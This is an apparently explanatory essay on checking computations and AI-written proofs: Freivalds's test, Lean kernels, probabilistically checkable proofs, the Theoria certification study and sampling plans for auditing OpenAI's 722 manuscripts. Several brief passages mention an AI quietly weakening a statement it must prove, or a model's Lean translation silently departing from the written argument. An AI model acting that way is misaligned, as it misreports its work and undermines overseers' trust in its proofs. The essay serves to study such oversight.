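The method never calculates AB, and multiplying a matrix by a list takes at most a million multiplications, so each round takes at most three million.

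For a small example, let

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8],

where the semicolons separate the rows. The true product is [19 22; 43 50]. Suppose the program reports [19 22; 43 51]. With r = (0, 1), Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), but Cr is (22, 51), so the test finds the error. With r = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), and the test misses it. Of the four possible lists, the two that end in 1 reveal the error.

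A wrong product always has at least this chance of being caught. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has an entry d that isn't zero, in some row i and column j. Entry i of the list Dr is

d × rⱼ + s,

where s depends only on the other coin tosses. If rⱼ changes from 0 to 1, this sum changes by d, so it cannot be zero in both cases. At least one of the two equally likely values of rⱼ therefore exposes the error, and the chance of missing it is at most 1/2. With 20 independent lists, the chance is at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

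Twenty rounds take at most 60 million multiplications, or 6% of the number needed to calculate the product. With the same number of multiplications, auditors could instead recalculate 60,000 single entries and would have a 6% chance of finding the error.

The claim that C is correct has no margin, since one wrong entry makes it false, but this test can still confirm it with little computation. The bound also holds for deliberate errors, as long as the program commits to C before r is chosen at random, because a producer who knew r in advance could choose errors that cancel out. If the program rounds its numbers, the test must allow for small differences, and an error smaller than the allowance could pass.

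Freivalds's test checks one answer and doesn't show whether the program will be right next time. But it is fast enough to run on every answer, so a change in usage or a hostile input no longer matters. In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan extended the idea to other problems and called it program checking. For instance, if a program claims to have found the factors of a large number, a user can multiply them and compare the result with the original number.

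These checks depend on mathematical properties that a payroll system or a web browser as a whole doesn't have. Developers can still have an AI system write a proof that a program meets its specification, and a computer can check every step. As *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out, users then have to trust only the specification and the proof checker, although a model may quietly weaken the statement it has to prove.

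## Auditing AI-written proofs

A mathematical proof is valid only if every step is, so it has no margin. Suppose an AI system writes a 300-step proof with one false step. A mathematician who checks 60 steps at random has a 20% chance of finding it, and would have to check 285 for a 95% chance.

Some faults in a proof aren't in any of its written steps. A proof may omit a case or depend on an unstated assumption. Every written step can then be correct, and no sample of those steps can include the missing case or assumption.

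### Valid proofs and true theorems

The reported outcome that a proof audit tests can be either that the proof is valid or that the theorem is true. One false step makes the proof invalid but does not disprove the theorem, and mathematicians can often repair a flawed proof. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI check flagged errors in 29 AI-written proofs, and experts confirmed 26 of them. The AI system then retried those 26 and produced an acceptable proof every time. These theorems already had human proofs, however, and a flawed proof of an open problem may be much harder to repair.

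*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes similar results for new mathematics. An AI checking system called OSVerify examined eleven preprints in which OpenAI claimed progress on central problems. It found a nontrivial mistake in each one that OpenAI's internal review had missed, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after revision.

Checking a sample of steps estimates the share that are false, but it doesn't establish whether the proof's conclusion is true. A proof with 20 false steps may have a true conclusion if each step is easy to repair, and a conclusion may be false even when only one step is.

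Having an AI system read every step is better than sampling, but only if it detects the errors. The same paper describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks by models from Anthropic and OpenAI found no error in an early draft. OSVerify then found one that affected three places. If each round had had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, the chance of all twelve missing it would have been 1 in 4,096. Either the error was very hard for these models to detect, or they tend to miss the same kinds of errors. The paper's examples are selected successes, so they don't show how many errors OSVerify misses.

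### Checking every step by computer

A proof in Lean allows a full check that doesn't depend on anyone noticing errors. In ordinary mathematical writing, an author can write "by symmetry, we may assume that x is positive" and expect readers to work out why. A Lean proof must spell out the reasoning until every step applies one of a few basic rules, and a small program called the kernel checks each step.

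The kernel needs no mathematical insight, and it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. An AI system can search for a proof by any method, however unreliable, because the kernel rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow. Since checking every step takes little computation, auditors don't need to sample them.

The expensive part is writing the formal version, and AI systems now do much of this work too. The kernel then establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, the basic assumptions of the system. People still have to check that:

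- the formal statement says what the mathematician meant;
- the definitions it uses have their intended meanings;
- the proof adds no axioms of its own and has no gaps. Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, that authors can put in place of a missing argument.

Lean can automatically list a proof's axioms and gaps, but checking the statement and definitions requires judgement. For example, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero in Lean, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A formula copied symbol for symbol from a textbook can therefore mean something different in Lean.

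#### Formal statements that were wrong

Bailey and Polu (2022), in *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, discuss a mistake in a formal statement that OpenAI had published. The statement gave bx + a as the formula for the function f, when it was the formula for g. Bolton Bailey pointed this out on a forum for Lean users, and Stanislas Polu of OpenAI agreed that the statement was inaccurate.

A slip like this can make a proof worthless. Suppose the problem also says that f(x) = ax + b and that a and b are different. If the formal version gives both formulas to f, setting x to 0 shows that b = a, which contradicts the assumption. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the kernel would accept a proof of any answer, right or wrong.

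A formal statement can also be correct but too easy. Chen and Myers (2022) discuss a formal version of a 1961 International Mathematical Olympiad problem that was weaker than the original. Tom Chen said he had at first assumed that reports of AI systems solving Olympiad problems referred to the original problems.

Such mistakes are common even after people have reviewed the statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements from a leading journal that researchers translated into Lean by hand and reviewed. The researchers then had AI models search for faults and checked what the models found. Eleven of the 50 translations contained mistakes. Seven other translations were faithful, but the original papers had each left out an assumption, usually trivial, without which the theorem was false. The researchers fixed the faults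 before releasing the dataset and know of no others. FormalConjectures, a larger collection with 3,604 statements, has had 511 such corrections.

A formal statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so people can check all of it. They need to know both Lean and the subject, and they may still disagree about what a theorem means. In October 2026, OpenAI gave a committee of five physicists a 1,147-page manuscript on Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between particles. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post highly critical of OpenAI, the committee's assessment of the central part was mainly a check that the Lean version agrees with the claims in prose. The post also disputes OpenAI's claim that another part completes the Standard Model of particle physics, arguing that the construction lacks the Higgs field the Standard Model requires.

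#### Lean proofs that differ from the written proof

A Lean proof of a faithful statement shows that the theorem is true. It doesn't show that the written proof is valid, because the AI system that translates it may change the argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a simple example. The theorem says that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

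is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to turn this argument into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean code passed might have concluded that the written proof was right.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI published a paper and an accompanying Lean proof, claiming that some solutions break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function and its derivatives using four extra derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs five. In another case, the paper and the Lean proof differ in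 both the bound and the argument for it.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean version, provided it states the theorem faithfully. Mathematicians who want to reuse a lemma from the paper have to check that lemma separately.

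The paper also proves that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because no program can resolve all the ambiguities in ordinary language. This doesn't prevent experts from checking a particular statement.

### Giving a proof a margin

Freivalds's test finds a single wrong entry in a large table because it combines all the entries. In 1992, six computer scientists showed that a similar shortcut exists for any formal proof. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) gives Mordechai Rorvig's example of a million people sharing a restaurant bill. Normally, one of them would have to add up every line to check the total, but the bill can be rewritten so that a few queries are enough.

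The theorem concerns probabilistically checkable proofs. Take the claim that a formal statement has a proof of at most n steps. The prover can rewrite such a proof in a longer form, whose length grows only as a fixed power of n. A checker then reads a few symbols at random places in the new version. The number of symbols is the same for every n, and the check has two properties:

- If the claim is true and the prover has rewritten a valid proof correctly, the checker always accepts.
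- If the claim is false, the checker rejects with a probability of at least one half, whatever the prover has written.

As with Freivalds's test, repeating the check makes a false claim very unlikely to pass, provided the prover commits to the whole text before the checker chooses where to look.

#### How one error spreads

The method relies on a property of polynomials, and the simplest example is that two different straight lines cross at most once. Suppose two people each have a pair of numbers, (a, b), and want to know whether their pairs are the same. Each writes a table of a + bx for the 100 values of x from 0 to 99. If the pairs differ in even one number, the tables agree in at most one of the 100 rows, so comparing one random row will reveal the difference at least 99% of the time.

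Longer lists need curves of higher degree. A list of 300 numbers defines a polynomial of degree at most 299, and two different polynomials of this kind can agree in at most 299 places. If the tables have 30,000 rows, at least 99% of the rows will differ. If the original lists differ in only one entry, checking a random entry has a 1 in 300 chance of finding the difference.

In a probabilistically checkable proof, the prover writes all the steps as a table of a polynomial's values. The rules of the formal language become polynomial equations, and if a step breaks a rule, an equation that should hold at every point fails at almost all of them. The checker tests the equations at a few random points. It must also test whether the table comes from a polynomial, because a dishonest prover could fill it with anything. The full construction uses polynomials in several variables and applies the same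 idea to its own checks until the number of symbols the checker reads no longer depends on n.

One wrong step in 300 could invalidate the original proof. After the rewriting, a false claim leaves errors in a fixed share of the places a checker might look, so checking a small sample is enough.

#### Why it doesn't work on ordinary prose

A rule can become an equation only if it is completely formal. No equation can express whether "it is easy to see that" is justified, because that depends on a reader's judgement. As an earlier section explained, no general method can quickly check an output that depends on every such judgement. Robustness doesn't help here, because one wrong judgement can invalidate a proof. Signed answers don't help either, because a mathematician would have to judge every step before signing. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes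 another way around the limit, a debate between two AI systems, but this method assumes that one of them is honest.

The computing power required has also limited the method's use. Woodcock and colleagues report that early implementations were very slow, and that by 2022 newer ones were much faster but still handled only fairly small computations, mainly because the prover had to do so much work. If an AI system has already written a Lean proof, the kernel can usually check all of it, so rewriting the proof would help only if it were extremely long or its author wanted to keep it secret.

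### Certifying some answers and declining the rest

When there is no formal proof, developers can have AI models judge each step of a written one and accept only the answers that pass. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested this approach with a system called Theoria:

1. A model answers the question.
2. A second model rewrites the answer as a chain of steps. It must justify each step by a citation, a calculation or information in the question.
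3. Other models judge the steps, and a filter removes trivial objections.
4. The system tries to repair any step that fails. It then either certifies the answer or declines to.

The researchers used small open models on 100 science questions from GPQA, the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and 100 easier problems from MATH-500. They ran each set three times. The table shows results for their main setup, in which Qwen3-14B answered the questions and judged the steps, and gpt-oss-20b rewrote the answers.

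| Questions | First answers that were right | Share of attempts certified | Certified answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3% | 35.0% | 87.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 48.9% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| MATH-500 | 96.7% | 86.7% | 98.5% |

Certification helped most on the harder questions, but the system left most of them unanswered. The AIME result is also uncertain because it rests on only 19 certified answers.

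On GPQA, about 131 of the 300 first answers were wrong, and the system certified 13 wrong answers, or about one for every ten wrong first answers. Unlike a 10% risk limit, this rate comes with no guarantee that it would hold on other questions. The system could try up to three answers to each question, so some of the 13 may not have been first answers.

A simpler method did nearly as well. The researchers had Qwen3-14B answer each GPQA question eight times, which used about as much output as Theoria, and accepted an answer only if all eight agreed. This also covered 35% of the questions, and 82.9% of the accepted answers were right. Theoria's figure was 4.8 percentage points higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% range runs from −8.2 to 18.5.

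Many of the answers that Theoria didn't certify never reached the judges. In a separate test on 100 questions, 88 runs finished, and 52 of those ended because the system couldn't put the answer into the required form. On AIME, 69 of the 90 attempts broke down before the system reached a decision. Auditors therefore can't treat a lack of certification as evidence that something is wrong with an answer.

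#### Right answers with rejected proofs

The researchers also asked stronger models from outside the system to judge the 105 certified GPQA chains without seeing the answer key. These auditors accepted between 61.0% and 67.6% of the chains, depending on how the researchers combined the verdicts, although 87.6% of the final answers were right. A GPT model examined all 105 chains and rejected 34, 20 for unsupported steps and 14 for incorrect steps. The final answer was right in 25 of the rejected chains.

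The answer key only shows whether the conclusion is true, so a high score doesn't show that the reasoning is valid. But the outside auditors may also have been wrong. They saw a shortened version of each chain, and neither people nor a formal proof checker confirmed their verdicts. The results also depended heavily on the choice of auditor. Smaller open models accepted about 89% to 94% of the same chains, and their agreement on which ones to reject was barely better than chance.

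Theoria's own judges reported unstated assumptions more often than any other fault, at 44.4% of the total. The system could sometimes resolve such a complaint by recording the assumption as a standard convention. Of the 54 answers it certified without a recorded convention, 52 were right, compared with 40 of the 51 it certified with one. Questions that need extra assumptions may just be harder, but auditors could reasonably start with the answers that have recorded conventions.

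### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is large enough to audit as a collection, with each manuscript as a unit. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) reports that the 722 manuscripts cover 372 groups of related problems and that some run to 170 or 200 pages. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI's catalogue of the Lean proofs marked their review status as "unchecked".

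The auditors would first have to decide what counts as a flawed manuscript. All eleven preprints that OSVerify examined would be flawed if any nontrivial mistake counts, but none would be if a manuscript counts as flawed only when its main result doesn't hold after repairs.

#### How many manuscripts to read

Suppose the claim is that at most 5% of the manuscripts are flawed. It is false if at least 37 of the 722 are. If the auditors draw n manuscripts at random, returning each one to the pile before the next draw, the chance of missing all 37 is

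(685/722)ⁿ.

This falls below 5% at n = 57, so 57 sound manuscripts would confirm the claim at 95% confidence. If the auditors never draw the same manuscript twice, 55 are enough.

Such a clean sample is unlikely unless flaws are rare. If 2% of the manuscripts are flawed, 57 draws will include at least one flawed manuscript about 68% of the time. The auditors could use a bet designed for a 2% error rate, as in the audit of 50,000 labels. They would then need about 230 draws on average, and each could take a specialist weeks to check.

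Lean proofs could reduce the work. Suppose 300 of the manuscripts had Lean proofs, and experts had confirmed that every formal statement was faithful to the original. Any flawed results would then be among the other 422, and 33 clean draws from those would be enough. But the mistakes in 11 of the 50 *Annals* translations suggest that the experts would have to examine all 300 statements carefully.

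#### Errors found so far

OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's account that an internal audit found the problems. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to clarifying assumptions.

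The auditors can take these known problems into account. If they test the collection as OpenAI first published it and count all 17 manuscripts as flawed, 20 flawed manuscripts among the other 705 would be enough to make the claim false. They would then need a clean sample of 105 manuscripts instead of 57. If they test the corrected collection instead, they need a new sample from the corrected manuscripts.

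The sign error also shows why checkers must follow a manuscript's references to others in the collection. A specialist who read one of the two dependent papers and assumed the borrowed construction was correct could have passed the paper. If every checker did this, the audit would count one flawed manuscript instead of three.

The known errors don't give an error rate for the whole collection, because they did not come from a random sample. Xie's survey covers 38 of the 372 groups, but he chose them for their prominence and did not set out to verify the proofs. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors that may be serious. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs, which are the majority.

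OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published only the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An audit of the 722 papers could therefore measure the quality of the release but not how often the model is right on a new problem.

#### One theorem in the collection

Even a successful audit would allow up to 36 flawed manuscripts, and it wouldn't identify them. A mathematician who wants to build on one theorem needs a full check of its proof and of everything the proof depends on.

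One of the manuscripts claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and it has no Lean proof. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report from late November, number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had simplified his own work. But nobody had yet verified the proof, and Kim didn't know whether anyone understood it. A random sample of 57 manuscripts would have about an 8% chance of including it.
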